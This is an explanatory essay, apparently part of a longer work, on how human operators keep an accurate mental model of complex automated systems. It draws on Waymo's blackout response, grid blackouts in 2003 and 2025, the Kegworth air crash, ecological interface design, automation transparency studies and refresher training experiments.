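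Waymo's managers had to decide with poor information. The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing that the power company's estimates of when power would return proved too optimistic. Waymo also wanted passengers already on board to reach their destinations, so it did not cancel their trips immediately.

Waymo has since introduced an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about failed traffic lights. The alert can help staff recognize a common cause that an assistant answering requests one by one might miss. The company can also mark a whole region as having a blackout, so that one decision replaces many confirmations. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the hearing that vehicles in such a region no longer need to contact an assistant at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*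 (2026).

These changes should help in the next blackout, but a flood or an earthquake could produce a surge of different questions. Zoox, another robotaxi company, uses a more general safeguard. Its letter to the same senator says it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can bring in more people, move work to another center or reduce the number of robotaxis in service. Zoox can reduce the fleet without having foreseen the cause of a surge, but this takes time because the vehicles on the road must still get somewhere safe while the requests are arriving.

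### Several reactors in one control room

Designers of small modular reactors also want one crew to run several units, but the units share equipment and the crew monitors them continuously. The first design that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission certified for the company NuScale has up to twelve reactors in a shared pool of water and one control room. The commission's standard staffing table does not cover more than two reactors per control room, so NuScale had to justify its crew size separately. It tested crews on demanding scenarios in a control room simulator.

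A simulator trial can include events that a measure of average demand would miss. Trainers can make a shared system fail, trigger alarms in several units at once, and observe whether the crew finds the cause and completes the urgent actions in time. The trial measures the capacity of a crew that divides the work, so dividing twelve reactors by the number of operators would not give each person's fan-out. The result also depends on the scenarios, since a crew that handles a failed pump in two units may not be able to handle a loss of power to all twelve.

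## What goes wrong when several systems fail together?

When the factory's power supply fails, the cooling and the network stop within seconds, so the power failure is their common cause. The failure then cascades through the remaining dependencies. Suppose line A stops after one minute because it has no settings, line B overheats after six, and packaging runs out of goods after nine. Two operators respond to the same alarms. The first knows all seven dependencies, but the second has never learned that the network needs the power supply.

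| Minutes | New alarms | Operator who knows P→N | Operator who does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power, cooling, network | Sees one power failure | Sees a power failure and a separate network fault |
| 1 | Line A | Expected this | Tries to restart the network to rescue line A |
| 6 | Line B | Has already shut it down safely | Is still working on the network |
| 9 | Packaging | Expected this | Has lost both lines |

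Both operators knew that line B needs cooling and had about six minutes to shut it down properly. The second operator spent that time trying to restart a network that had no power.

The coincidence should have made the second operator suspicious, although few people calculate the odds while alarms are sounding. If the network fails by itself once every two years, the chance of it failing in any particular ten minutes is about 1 in 105,000. Two independent faults within the same few seconds are much less likely than the operator's mental model missing a link between the systems.

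### Finding the first cause

In a real plant, each of these systems would set off several alarms. A stopped pump can trigger warnings for low flow, low pressure and high temperature. If each of the six systems raises five alarms, one power failure produces thirty in nine minutes. Engineers call this an alarm flood, and a common guideline sets the threshold at about ten new alarms in ten minutes per operator. Beyond that, alarms arrive faster than a person can read them and decide what to do.

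The number of alarms is a poor guide to the number of faults. An operator who knows the dependencies can shorten the list by crossing out every system that depends on another system in alarm. In the factory, the operator crosses out packaging because it depends on the lines, the lines because they depend on the cooling, and the cooling and the network because they depend on the power supply. Only the power supply is left. If the operator doesn't know that the network depends on the power supply (the arrow P→N), the same method leaves both, so the operator looks for two faults.

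The method can also mislead an operator whose arrows are all correct. If the power supply's sensor fails along with the power, no alarm comes from P, and the cooling and the network both look like first causes. A crossed-out system may also have its own fault. If the power cut damaged the pump, for example, the cooling will stay down after the power returns. The operator therefore has to treat the result as a first guess and check it against the displays.

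A flood of requests for help creates the same difficulty as a flood of alarms, as Waymo's assistants found when San Francisco's traffic lights went out.

### Staying with one fault

The second operator also kept working on the network while line B overheated. Researchers call this cognitive lockup, in which an operator stays with one fault and leaves another, possibly more urgent one unattended.

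Moray and Rotenberg (1989) recorded the eye movements and control actions of people running a simulated thermal-hydraulic plant. When people were dealing with a fault in one subsystem, they paid less attention to the others and tended to treat faults one at a time. Kerstholt and colleagues (1996) observed a similar tendency in people supervising several subsystems of a ship. Jipp (2016) studied how quickly people reacted to consecutive automation failures and related their speed to working memory and sustained attention. An operator would need both abilities to keep a second fault in mind while treating the first, although consecutive failures are easier to handle than overlapping ones.

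Dealing with one fault at a time is often the right choice. Suppose two equally urgent faults each need four minutes of work. An operator who finishes one before starting the other fixes them after four and eight minutes, an average of six. An operator who alternates every minute fixes them after seven and eight minutes, an average of 7.5, even if they lose no time remembering where they left off.

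Staying with the first fault becomes a mistake when the second has an earlier deadline. Suppose the network has a separate fault that takes six minutes to repair, while line B needs a one-minute shutdown before it overheats in the sixth minute. An operator who repairs the network first lets line B overheat, when shutting it down first would have delayed the network repair by only a minute. Operators therefore need to look at the second fault long enough to compare deadlines, even if they then return to the first.

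Dependencies between faults also change this comparison. If one fault causes the other, an operator should usually work on the cause, because treating the effect may achieve nothing. But a quick action further down the chain can still come first. Even an operator who fully understands the power failure should shut down line B before looking for the blown fuse. The experiments show that people tend to work through faults in sequence, but this alone does not show that they chose badly. To call this harmful lockup, a researcher has to show that a better order was available and that the participants could have recognized it.

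### How long does it take to catch up?

An operator called away from another task first has to find out what is happening. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how quickly people can do this with road traffic. They showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, each lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the surrounding cars on a map and indicated how fast each was moving relative to their own. Placement improved with longer clips until about 7 to 12 seconds, while speed judgments were still improving at 20 seconds.

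Participants therefore knew where things were before they knew how those things were changing, which an operator needs to know to predict what will happen next. These participants saw the scene from the start of each clip, whereas a remote operator may first have to find out which vehicle needs help, where it is and why it stopped.

Mutzenich (2022), in *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, expected remote operators to have less situation awareness than someone inside the vehicle, and tested whether extra information would help. Adding rear-view video to the front view made situation awareness worse. People made a driving-related choice faster and more accurately when they watched 360-degree video through a headset instead of on a screen. More information can evidently slow down someone who has just arrived, perhaps because they need time to look at it.

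Operators may need minutes to understand the state of a plant, compared with seconds for a road scene, so the operators Bainbridge described came in early. Structural knowledge shortens the search, but during a cascade the reading from the first display may be out of date by the time the operator has read the last. An operator who takes two minutes to check every display may miss line A's stop if it happens just after they check that line.

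### The North American blackout of 2003

On August 14, 2003, a blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. It started in the northern Ohio network of the utility FirstEnergy. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, used phone transcripts, logs and interviews to reconstruct what the operators knew.

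When a transmission line trips, or is disconnected by protective equipment, its power immediately flows through other lines serving the same area. Grid operators therefore try to keep the network able to lose any single line or power plant without overloading the rest. They check this with contingency analysis, a computer calculation of what would happen after each possible loss. FirstEnergy did not routinely run this analysis, and did not run it when a power plant near Cleveland tripped at 13:31.

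Shortly after 14:14, the program that produced FirstEnergy's alarms stalled. The rest of the control system kept collecting correct data, which operators could have found by searching many separate displays. They saw no reason to search because the system did not alert them that the alarms had stopped.

When the server that ran the alarm program failed at 14:41, the standby server did not help because it took over the program in its stalled condition. Thirteen minutes later, the standby server failed too. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds could take up to 59 seconds to refresh. Some paper charts in the control room kept scrolling while their pens drew the last valid reading as a flat line, which looks just like the line a steady grid would produce.

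FirstEnergy's computer staff received automatic pages about the servers but did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had solved the problem, unaware that the alarm program had frozen and that the restart had not fixed it. The operators did not know about either failure, although one log contains an entry about lost alarms marked 14:14. Someone may have added that entry later.

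| Time | What happened | What FirstEnergy's operators believed |
|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | The neighboring utility AEP reported that a shared line, Star–South Canton, had briefly tripped at 14:27 | Their own equipment showed nothing, so the report was wrong or did not concern them |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line tripped | They did not know |
| 15:19 | AEP called again with confirmation of the earlier trip | No alarms meant no problem |
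| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line tripped | They did not know |
| 15:35 | Power plants and another control center reported disturbances | Something was wrong, probably in local distribution or another company's network |
| 15:41–15:42 | Star–South Canton tripped for good | One operator realized that the computers were not updating |
| 15:45 | AEP reported more overloads | They might be losing their own system |
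| 15:56 | PJM, which coordinated the grid for AEP, warned of an overload on the Sammis–Star line | AEP must have lost major equipment |

The three lines tripped because they touched trees that had grown too tall. Harding–Chamberlin was carrying only 44 percent of its rated load, so operators would have seen no warning in the load figures. FirstEnergy later said it discovered the line's outage while responding to a call at 15:36, but the task force found no evidence in the logs or transcripts that anyone there knew of it before the blackout.

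Each call gave the operators a chance to correct their outdated picture of the grid, but they used that picture to judge the calls and concluded that the callers were mistaken. This would have been reasonable if the alarm system had been working, since a real trip at their end of the line should have triggered an alarm. They didn't question their belief that the absence of alarms meant everything was normal. They also rarely shared the clues with one another, so nobody had all of them.

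Some information really was wrong. At 15:45 a tree-trimming crew reported seeing a fault on the Eastlake–Juniper line. The operator could see power flowing on that line and was right to doubt the report. The crew had seen a fault on the nearby Hanna–Juniper line.

Operators at the Midwest ISO (MISO), which monitored the reliability of FirstEnergy's part of the grid, also had an incomplete picture of the grid. MISO's software for estimating the state of the grid had developed a problem at 12:15. An analyst fixed it, forgot to switch the automatic runs back on and went to lunch. Someone noticed at about 14:40, but the software then failed again because it still treated a tripped line in southern Ohio as connected. At 15:09 a MISO operator mistakenly confirmed that this line was in service. The software did not fully return to normal until 16:04.

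An alarm that names a component is of little use to operators who have no time to work out what depends on it. MISO received alarms about FirstEnergy's circuit breakers, but its operators missed them. They had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and often had to look again to find which monitored part of the grid that line affected.

AEP recognized one overload but chose a remedy that would have done little. At 15:35 it asked PJM to arrange a 350-megawatt cut in power trades to relieve Star–South Canton, unaware that Hanna–Juniper had tripped three minutes earlier. Most of the power on the overloaded line was serving customers in the area and had little to do with the trades. Only disconnecting customers around Cleveland would have relieved it. AEP's operators had noticed the overload, but their structural knowledge did not extend far enough into FirstEnergy's network.

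Even with a better understanding, the operators would have had limited time to act. After the Harding–Chamberlin line tripped, the rules allowed FirstEnergy 30 minutes to restore a safety margin, but the Hanna–Juniper line tripped after 26. In the investigators' simulations, disconnecting 500 to 1,000 megawatts of demand before 15:41 would have kept the Sammis–Star line in service. Shortly before that line tripped at 16:05:57, keeping it in service would have required disconnecting 1,500 megawatts. After it tripped, the cascade spread far beyond Ohio.

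FirstEnergy's operators thus had about an hour from the first of these line failures to the point of no return. Even with an accurate mental model, they might not have acted in time. FirstEnergy could disconnect few customers by remote control and normally sent people out to do it. The operators also did not follow the company's emergency procedures in the minutes after they realized their system was in trouble. But they could not consider disconnecting customers while they thought the trouble was somewhere else.

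### Kegworth: when the evidence seems to agree

The operators in Ohio dismissed reports that contradicted their model. In the Kegworth air accident, the pilots' model was wrong but seemed to pass a test. Besnard, Greathead and Baxter (2004) analyze the accident in *When Mental Models Go Wrong*.

On January 8, 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing on a flight from London to Belfast when a fan blade broke in the left engine. The pilots felt strong vibration and smelled smoke. The captain reasoned that the smoke came from the passenger cabin and therefore from the right engine, which supplied the cabin air on the older 737s he knew. On the 737-400, the left engine also supplied part of the cabin.

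The pilots disconnected the autothrottle, the system that sets engine power, and throttled back the right engine. The smoke and vibration eased, so they shut down the right engine, which was healthy. The damaged left engine had been running more smoothly since the autothrottle stopped adjusting its fuel flow. It kept running at reduced power during the descent to East Midlands Airport, then failed when the pilots needed more thrust on the final approach. The aircraft crashed beside a motorway near Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

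According to Besnard and colleagues, the pilots erred because two events happened in the order they expected, and they took this co-occurrence as evidence that the first event had caused the second. When the pilots throttled back the right engine, their action failed one of the conditions Waldmann and Hagmayer list for a trustworthy intervention, because disconnecting the autothrottle had also affected the left engine.

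The same thing could happen in the factory. If the reserve pump starts by itself just as the operator resets the network, both lines may recover, and the operator will credit the reset and stop looking. In the aircraft, too, the improvement made further checks seem unnecessary. The vibration gauge still showed a problem in the left engine, but such gauges had a reputation for being unreliable on older aircraft. Nobody told the pilots that some passengers and cabin crew had seen flames on the left. The captain began to review what had happened, but radio traffic interrupted him.

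Unlike FirstEnergy's operators, the pilots had working instruments, and a deliberate check could have exposed the mistake at any time while the left engine was still running. But making that check would have required them to doubt an explanation that appeared to have worked.

### The Iberian blackout of 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), published by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as the first blackout of its kind. A 49-member expert panel, led by people from two unaffected grid operators, attributed it to a combination of many factors.

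The cascade involved voltage, which generators can lower by absorbing reactive power, a component of alternating current that does no useful work. If the voltage rises too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves and stop absorbing reactive power. That pushes the voltage higher and causes more generators to disconnect. Each generator therefore depends on the others to keep the voltage within limits.

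About half an hour earlier, the operators had been dealing with a different problem, as power flows oscillated across the grid from 12:03 to 12:08 and again from 12:19 to 12:22. Operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines, following a protocol the two countries had agreed on. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, this calmed the oscillations but raised the voltage. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the British energy research center UKERC, treats this side effect as a warning to check whether established procedures still suit a changing grid.

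By 12:32 the oscillations had subsided and voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts. A minute and a half later the grid had collapsed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rise as large renewable plants reduce their output and small ones drop out |
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 megawatts start to disconnect across several provinces |
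| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

22 seconds passed between the first large disconnection and the loss of synchronism. The participants who watched traffic clips needed about that long to judge the speeds of a few cars. An operator would also have had to recognize an unfamiliar kind of cascade, then choose and carry out a remedy.

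Operators could in principle have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. According to the ENTSO-E Expert Panel's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the findings, about 58 percent of the Spanish reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the other reactors when the voltage was low during the oscillations. They had to switch reactors by hand and had no time to connect the rest. After the first large group of generators was lost, there was practically no time for operators to intervene.

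Understanding could have made more difference before 12:32, when an operator who expected the calming measures to leave the voltage vulnerable might have reconnected reactors earlier. But operators lacked some of the information they needed. According to pv magazine, they could not see in real time how far generators' supply of reactive power fell short of what the system required. They also could not monitor most small rooftop solar systems. Some larger generators disconnected at lower voltages than the rules permitted, so even an operator who knew the rules would have predicted their behavior wrongly.

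*Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, gives more weight to the operators' situation. It counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage control that morning. It warns that so many actions can impair situation awareness, and that rapid switching can outpace the tools that calculate its consequences. The measurements also showed the voltage reacting unusually strongly to the operators' actions, so operators whose mental model was built on ordinary days would probably have underestimated the effect of each switch.

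This is a plausible account of how operators might lose track, but it doesn't show that they did. EPRI based it on the panel's earlier factual report and other data. The Spanish utilities Iberdrola and Endesa paid for the work, and they have an interest in how much blame falls on the grid operator. EPRI notes that the public reports do not document which decision aids the control room had or how they performed. Without that information, outsiders can't reconstruct the operators' beliefs minute by minute, as investigators did for Ohio.

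The parties also disagree about what the final report implies. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, reads it as attributing no cause of the blackout to the company. pv magazine reads it as spreading responsibility among Red Eléctrica, the generators and the regulations. The panel did not assign liability. Its simplified diagram of root causes includes the slow manual switching of reactors but not misdiagnosis by operators.

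The automatic defenses in both countries were fast enough to act in those 22 seconds, and they disconnected customers as designed. But their designers had mainly planned for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, while this cascade came from high voltage. EPRI points out that disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further.

The panel recommended automatic control of the reactors, among other changes. This would address the lack of time, and the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. It would also give operators another automated system to supervise, which might switch several reactors before they look at the display.

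## Can displays keep the dependencies in view?

An operator who can see the dependencies on a screen doesn't have to remember them. Traditional control room displays don't show them, because each indicator gives the reading of a single sensor. *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1990) compares using such displays to tying a shoe by typing commands to two robotic arms. The only feedback comes from fifteen gauges showing the three coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. A person might eventually work out from the gauges that a lace had snapped, but anyone looking at the shoe would see it at once.

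The factory's operator has a similar problem. One display shows that the cooling is running and another that line B is running, but neither shows that line B needs the cooling. *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) reviews evidence that operators tend to treat subsystems as independent if the display doesn't show how one affects the other, especially if the two are far apart. In an experiment by Erik Hollnagel, even control engineers often acted as if the process were built the way it looked on the screen. If people rely on the screen this much, it makes sense to show the dependencies there.

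### Five descriptions of one factory

A designer can choose what to display by listing possible faults and showing whatever the operator needs to diagnose each one, but that can't help with a fault nobody listed. Researchers at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, where Rasmussen worked, reviewed 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 accidents in air transport. They found that the errors behind the accidents arose in unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have.

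Rasmussen therefore started from how a plant works when nothing is wrong. His abstraction hierarchy describes the same plant several times, from its purpose down to its physical layout. Five levels have proved useful for process control:

| Level | What it describes | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for | Delivering packed goods on time |
| Abstract function | Flows of mass, energy, information or value | Cooling removes as much heat as the lines produce; packaging receives what the lines make |
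| Generalized function | The basic jobs the plant has to do | Supplying power, removing heat, sending settings, producing, packing |
| Physical function | The components and their connections | Main pump, reserve pump with its battery, pipes to both lines |
| Physical form | What the components look like and where they are | The main power cables and the lines' separate feed share a duct |

Each level shows why the level below it is there and how the level above it is achieved. The reserve pump is there to remove heat, which keeps the lines running so that the goods get out. These levels connect means with ends, unlike Moray's lattice, which connects causes with effects.

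The seven arrows still appear, but within the levels. The abstract function level shows what flows along each one. P→C and P→N carry energy, C→A and C→B take heat away, N→A carries information, and A→K and B→K carry goods. An operator who knows this can also rule out some effects. For example, a cooling failure can overheat line A, but it can't give the line wrong settings.

If deliveries fall behind, the operator can start at the top level, find out which flow is wrong and inspect only the equipment that serves it. Vicente and Rasmussen cite studies of programmers, repair technicians and nuclear operators whose problem solving fitted such levels. In nearly all the studies, people began with a general description and then narrowed the search. Vicente and Rasmussen do not claim that experts store their knowledge in this form.

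### A fault as a broken relation

Ecological interface design turns the hierarchy into a display. The name comes from ecological psychology, which studies people together with their surroundings. The display shows constraints, which are relations that hold as long as the system works properly. A fault breaks at least one constraint, so an operator who can see the constraints may detect a fault that no designer foresaw.

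Take the leak that stayed hidden behind a steady temperature for eight days. Suppose the cooling pump can deliver 20 liters per second and normally delivers 12. As long as the pipes are sound,

flow out − flow back = 0.

On the first day of the leak, the pump sends out 13 liters per second and 12 come back. An ordinary display shows the pump at 65 percent of capacity and a normal temperature. An ecological display might use the two flows to set the heights of a bar's two ends, so that the bar is level when the flows match. The bar would tilt on the first day, a week before the temperature starts to rise.

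The display needs to show both flows, because an operator who sees only one can't tell whether the constraint still holds. Since nobody knows which constraint a future fault will break, Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that the display has to show every constraint that matters to the plant's goals. They also appeal to the idea behind Conant and Ashby's theorem, that a good controller needs a model, but the argument about broken constraints doesn't depend on it.

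Vicente and Rasmussen want one display to support practiced movements, familiar rules and slow reasoning. Operators should be able to act directly on what they see, for instance by dragging a valve symbol with a mouse. Each visual cue should correspond to one constraint. The display should also show the levels of the hierarchy, as an "externalized mental model" that helps operators think through an unfamiliar fault.

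A cue that doesn't correspond to a constraint can fail just when operators need it. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators used the level in one vessel, the pressurizer, to judge how much water was in the reactor's main cooling circuit. This usually worked, but once the water in the circuit began to boil, the level no longer showed how much was left, and the operators kept using it. Vicente and Rasmussen would have displayed directly whether the circuit had reached boiling conditions.

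### Six months with a simulated plant

Vicente tested these ideas on DURESS, the Dual Reservoir System Simulation, which imitates an industrial process with water and heat. His ecological display is organized around mass and energy balances, according to *What Does an Ecological Interface Look Like* (2018). The operator can compare what flows into a reservoir with what flows out. A conventional display for the same plant showed only the component settings and the operator's target values.

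In an early experiment, people with and without theoretical expertise watched recordings of the process, recalled the final readings and judged whether anything was wrong. They received no training or feedback, so they couldn't rely on habit. Vicente and Rasmussen describe the results as preliminary support for their approach, but watching unfamiliar recordings is very different from running a plant for months.

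Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente therefore followed a few participants for six months as they ran DURESS II, an interactive version of DURESS. One group used an ecological display and the other a conventional diagram of pipes and instruments. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports that participants started, adjusted and shut down the plant, and managed routine and non-routine faults.

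In *Exploring Short-Term Training Effects of Ecological Interfaces*, Borst, Visser and colleagues (2019) report that students who used the ecological display gained skill and knowledge over the six months and organized what they knew around functions and goals. But some learned only what to do with the shapes on the screen and came to depend on the display. The study had so few participants that the display's effect is hard to separate from differences between individuals.

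Borst and colleagues give two reasons why some students gained little. The students had no initial training and had to work out for themselves what the display meant, and some never reflected on what it showed. A factory operator could likewise learn to turn a valve until the tilting bar is level, and run the cooling that way for years without asking why the two flows should match.

The evidence about knowledge has its own weakness. The researchers asked the students to write instructions for controlling the plant, and people describing their methods afterwards may make them sound more orderly than they were.

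### Does the knowledge remain without the display?

A display that makes the work easier may spare operators the effort that builds a mental model. Borst and colleagues tested this by training 16 novices in a simplified air traffic control task and then removing the ecological display. For each aircraft, the display marked a triangle of speeds and headings that would bring it too close to another aircraft. The controller resolved a conflict by moving the aircraft's speed arrow out of the triangle. The triangle showed how the safe choices for one aircraft depended on the movement of another.

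Both groups learned the same five rules of thumb, such as sending the slower of two crossing aircraft behind the faster. One group also practiced with the triangles. On the second day of training, both groups practiced on an ordinary radar screen and then took a final test on it, which had five short scenes with three aircraft each. The participants thought aloud so that they wouldn't have to describe their methods afterwards. The researchers excluded one participant from each group for unusual behavior.

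The groups did not differ significantly in how well they recognized and resolved conflicts. But participants who had trained with the triangles weighed possible solutions against wider goals more often, in 11 of 35 cases compared with 4 of 35 in the other group. Their aircraft also flew shorter detours in four of the five scenes. In one scene where the usual rule gave the wrong answer, one of the seven participants who had trained with the triangles chose a wrong solution, compared with three of the seven in the other group, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

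The display apparently did not stop these novices from thinking, but they tended to respond more slowly, and suddenly losing the display may have confused them. They had received the instruction that the DURESS II students lacked, which may be why the display helped them reason instead of replacing their reasoning.

Deerenberg, van Paassen and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of an Ecological Interface on Flight Training Effectiveness*, found that novice pilots with an ecological display performed better at first and flew more consistently than a control group, but their final performance was not significantly different. Together, the two experiments suggest that such displays can help people learn a task, but the participants in both were controlling aircraft all the time. An operator who only glances at a level bar for two years gets much less practice using it.

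### Showing what the automation is doing

An ecological display shows the plant, but operators also need to know what the automation is doing to it. Transparency means showing operators what an automated system is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen. For example, the cooling system might display: "Reserve pump running. Main pump lost pressure. Temperature should hold until 6 p.m."

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments that compared more and less transparent automation in safety-critical work. They found 17, more than half of them military. Eight used a model with three levels of information: the system's current state and plans, its reasoning, and its predictions with their uncertainty. The results depended on what participants had to do:

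| Participants' task | Experiments | Overall result of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Judging proposals from the automation | 6 | Better at accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones, with no added workload |
| Supervising and stepping in when necessary | 5 | Mostly better situation awareness and performance, often with less workload |
| Monitoring only | 6 | No clear pattern |

The clearest benefits came when participants had a decision to make. An operator who rarely intervenes spends most of the time monitoring, where the evidence is weakest (bottom row). Only one of the six monitoring experiments measured situation awareness, workload and performance together, and it found no effect on any of them.

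More information didn't always improve situation awareness either. In one experiment, a robot announced what it detected and how it would turn. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision made no difference, perhaps because participants could guess the reason. Explaining a machine's behavior is more useful when the operator couldn't have worked out the reason.

Transparency can also distract people from the process. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear operators. In the first two, the displays showed automatic activity next to the components it affected, and operators detected more process deviations, responded faster and reported less workload. Situation awareness improved only in the second experiment, in which the system also explained what equipment had failed and why.

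In the third experiment, the automation ran the whole plant during a start-up and showed its activities on separate displays. Operators who had these displays noticed fewer deviations in the process and checked less information than those who did not. van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators lacked the capacity to monitor both the process and the automation, and that the separate displays drew their attention away. This experiment used a different kind of automation from the first two, so the placement of the displays may not be the only reason for the result. Still, six separate explanation screens would be a risky choice for the factory.

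The results also depended on how researchers measured awareness. In one of the 17 experiments, transparency improved awareness when measured with SAGAT, which checks people's answers against the true state, but not when people rated their own awareness in a questionnaire. Twelve of the experiments used non-experts, and some had as few as ten participants. Overall, transparency looks promising for operators who must judge or correct automation, but its value during long periods of monitoring is uncertain.

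### When an expected alert doesn't come

Transparency can also help an operator decide to do nothing. In the experiment on monitoring automated vehicles reported in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), each video had a timer showing how long the vehicle had been standing still and a message giving the reason. After ten seconds, the border of the video turned amber to show that the vehicle had stopped but would probably move again by itself.

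The researchers sometimes left out the amber alert during a long stop. They expected participants to miss more vehicles that needed help. Instead, participants intervened more often without the alert, both when a vehicle needed help and when it was only waiting. The alert therefore reduced unnecessary interventions, but also some needed ones.

Bogg and Birrell think that participants felt pressure to act when a vehicle stopped without explanation, and that the alert relieved this pressure by showing that the system had registered the stop. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely participants were to intervene (a correlation of 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out. These stops lasted 45 seconds on average, and participants couldn't see the passengers' progress. Some asked for further messages or a camera inside the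 vehicle.

Participants had learned to expect the amber border, so they may instead have taken its absence for a fault in the vehicle, which would have made intervening sensible. Alerts were also missing only in a vehicle's last event of a trial, so time spent watching may have contributed.

The messages influenced participants even more than the timer did. When a message requested help, participants intervened 92 percent of the time, and when it didn't, they left the vehicle alone 94 percent of the time. Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a message to confirm that all is going as expected and send none when it is unsure. This works if the vehicle can detect its own problems. A vehicle that wrongly reports normal operation would lead the operator to leave it alone.

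### What the display leaves out

A display can show only the dependencies its designers know about, as Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge. If nobody recorded that the factory's power cables share a duct, the display won't show it, and the operator may be less likely to think of it than someone with no diagram. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment on management decisions in which people with a deliberately incomplete diagram did worse than people with no diagram.

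In a study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, participants estimated how likely various failures were from a diagram of possible causes. Participants, including technical experts, tended to ignore causes missing from the diagram. An explicit reminder to consider other causes only partly helped. A note on the factory's screen saying "other connections may exist" would probably have a similarly limited effect.

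Displays also have to keep up with changes to the plant. If engineers give line B its own cooling unit and nobody updates the screen, every shift will see a dependency that no longer exists. A colleague might notice one operator's faulty memory in conversation, but is less likely to notice an error in a diagram they both trust.

Even a correct display depends on its sensors. If each flow meter in the cooling circuit can be off by 2 percent, two readings of a true flow of 12 liters per second could differ by almost half a liter per second. The bar would tilt slightly even in a circuit with no leak, and operators would learn to ignore small tilts, including those from small leaks. Some quantities have no suitable sensor. Software can sometimes calculate them from other readings, but the result depends on the designer's model being right.

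The constraints are also harder to find in some systems than in others. Water and heat obey physical laws, but the rule the network uses to choose settings for line A exists only in software, and a programmer can change it overnight. In 1992, Vicente and Rasmussen left open whether their approach would work outside process control. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* reports that designers have since tried it in other safety-critical work and run into several usability concerns and misconceptions.

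Finally, the display may fail along with the systems it shows. If its data come through the factory's network, a power failure stops the network too, and the screen may freeze with every bar level. When FirstEnergy's alarms stopped in 2003, its operators took the silence as a sign that all was well. Bogg and Birrell's participants acted when the amber border failed to appear, but they could see that a vehicle had stopped and knew that the alert was due after ten seconds. A frozen picture of a quiet factory gives no such clue. The designer can add one by showing the age of each reading and blanking those that are too old. A separate power supply and data connection would keep the display working through the failure, but would give the operator two more dependencies to know about.

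## Can practice and teamwork keep the model accurate?

Even a good display gives operators little practice using what it shows. Practice can refresh structural knowledge, state knowledge or the manual skill needed to intervene, but most practice methods refresh only one or two of these. Practice can also reinforce a wrong model, so it matters whether a method checks the operator's model against the real system.

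### Refresher training

Operators who haven't used a skill for months may not have lost it completely. *Is there one best way to support skill retention?* (Frank and Kluge, 2018) cites a theory that people keep what they have learned in long-term memory but lose access to it as competing knowledge becomes easier to recall. If so, operators might regain access through a short refresher, without repeating the whole course.

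In *Counteracting skill decay*, Kluge and Frank (2014) compared four refreshers for a start-up procedure in a simulated plant. In one study with 68 participants, practicing the procedure again and having to demonstrate it both preserved the skill, but demonstrating it was more mentally demanding. In a second study, also with 68 participants, people who rehearsed the procedure without carrying it out or took a test on it retained their knowledge of it, but their skill in performing it declined moderately. Operators who remember a procedure may therefore still make mistakes when they carry it out.

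Frank and Kluge then ran three larger experiments, each with 80 engineering students who were new to the task. The students spent two hours learning to start up a simulated wastewater plant. They had to set valves and heaters in the right order within three or four minutes, and check a tank level every 50 seconds. A week later, three-quarters of them had a refresher of about half an hour:

- The practice group started up the plant four times and could use the manual.
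- The test group had a single attempt, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.
- The rehearsal group did exercises on a computer, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a list, without running the plant.

Students took the final test a week after the refresher, although one passage in the paper says two weeks. The table shows the share of possible mistakes that students made on their first attempt.

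| Refresher | 13 steps in a fixed order | Later steps depend on a temperature | Two procedures at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |
| Rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| One test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |

Across all three experiments, students who had a refresher made fewer mistakes than those who did not, and practice worked better than a test. Differences among the four groups accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in mistakes not attributed to other factors (partial eta squared = 0.15). In the second experiment, however, the three refreshers taken together were not significantly better than no refresher.

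The practice group also had four attempts and a manual, while the test group had one attempt. Repetition may therefore explain the practice group's advantage, and four tests might have worked just as well.

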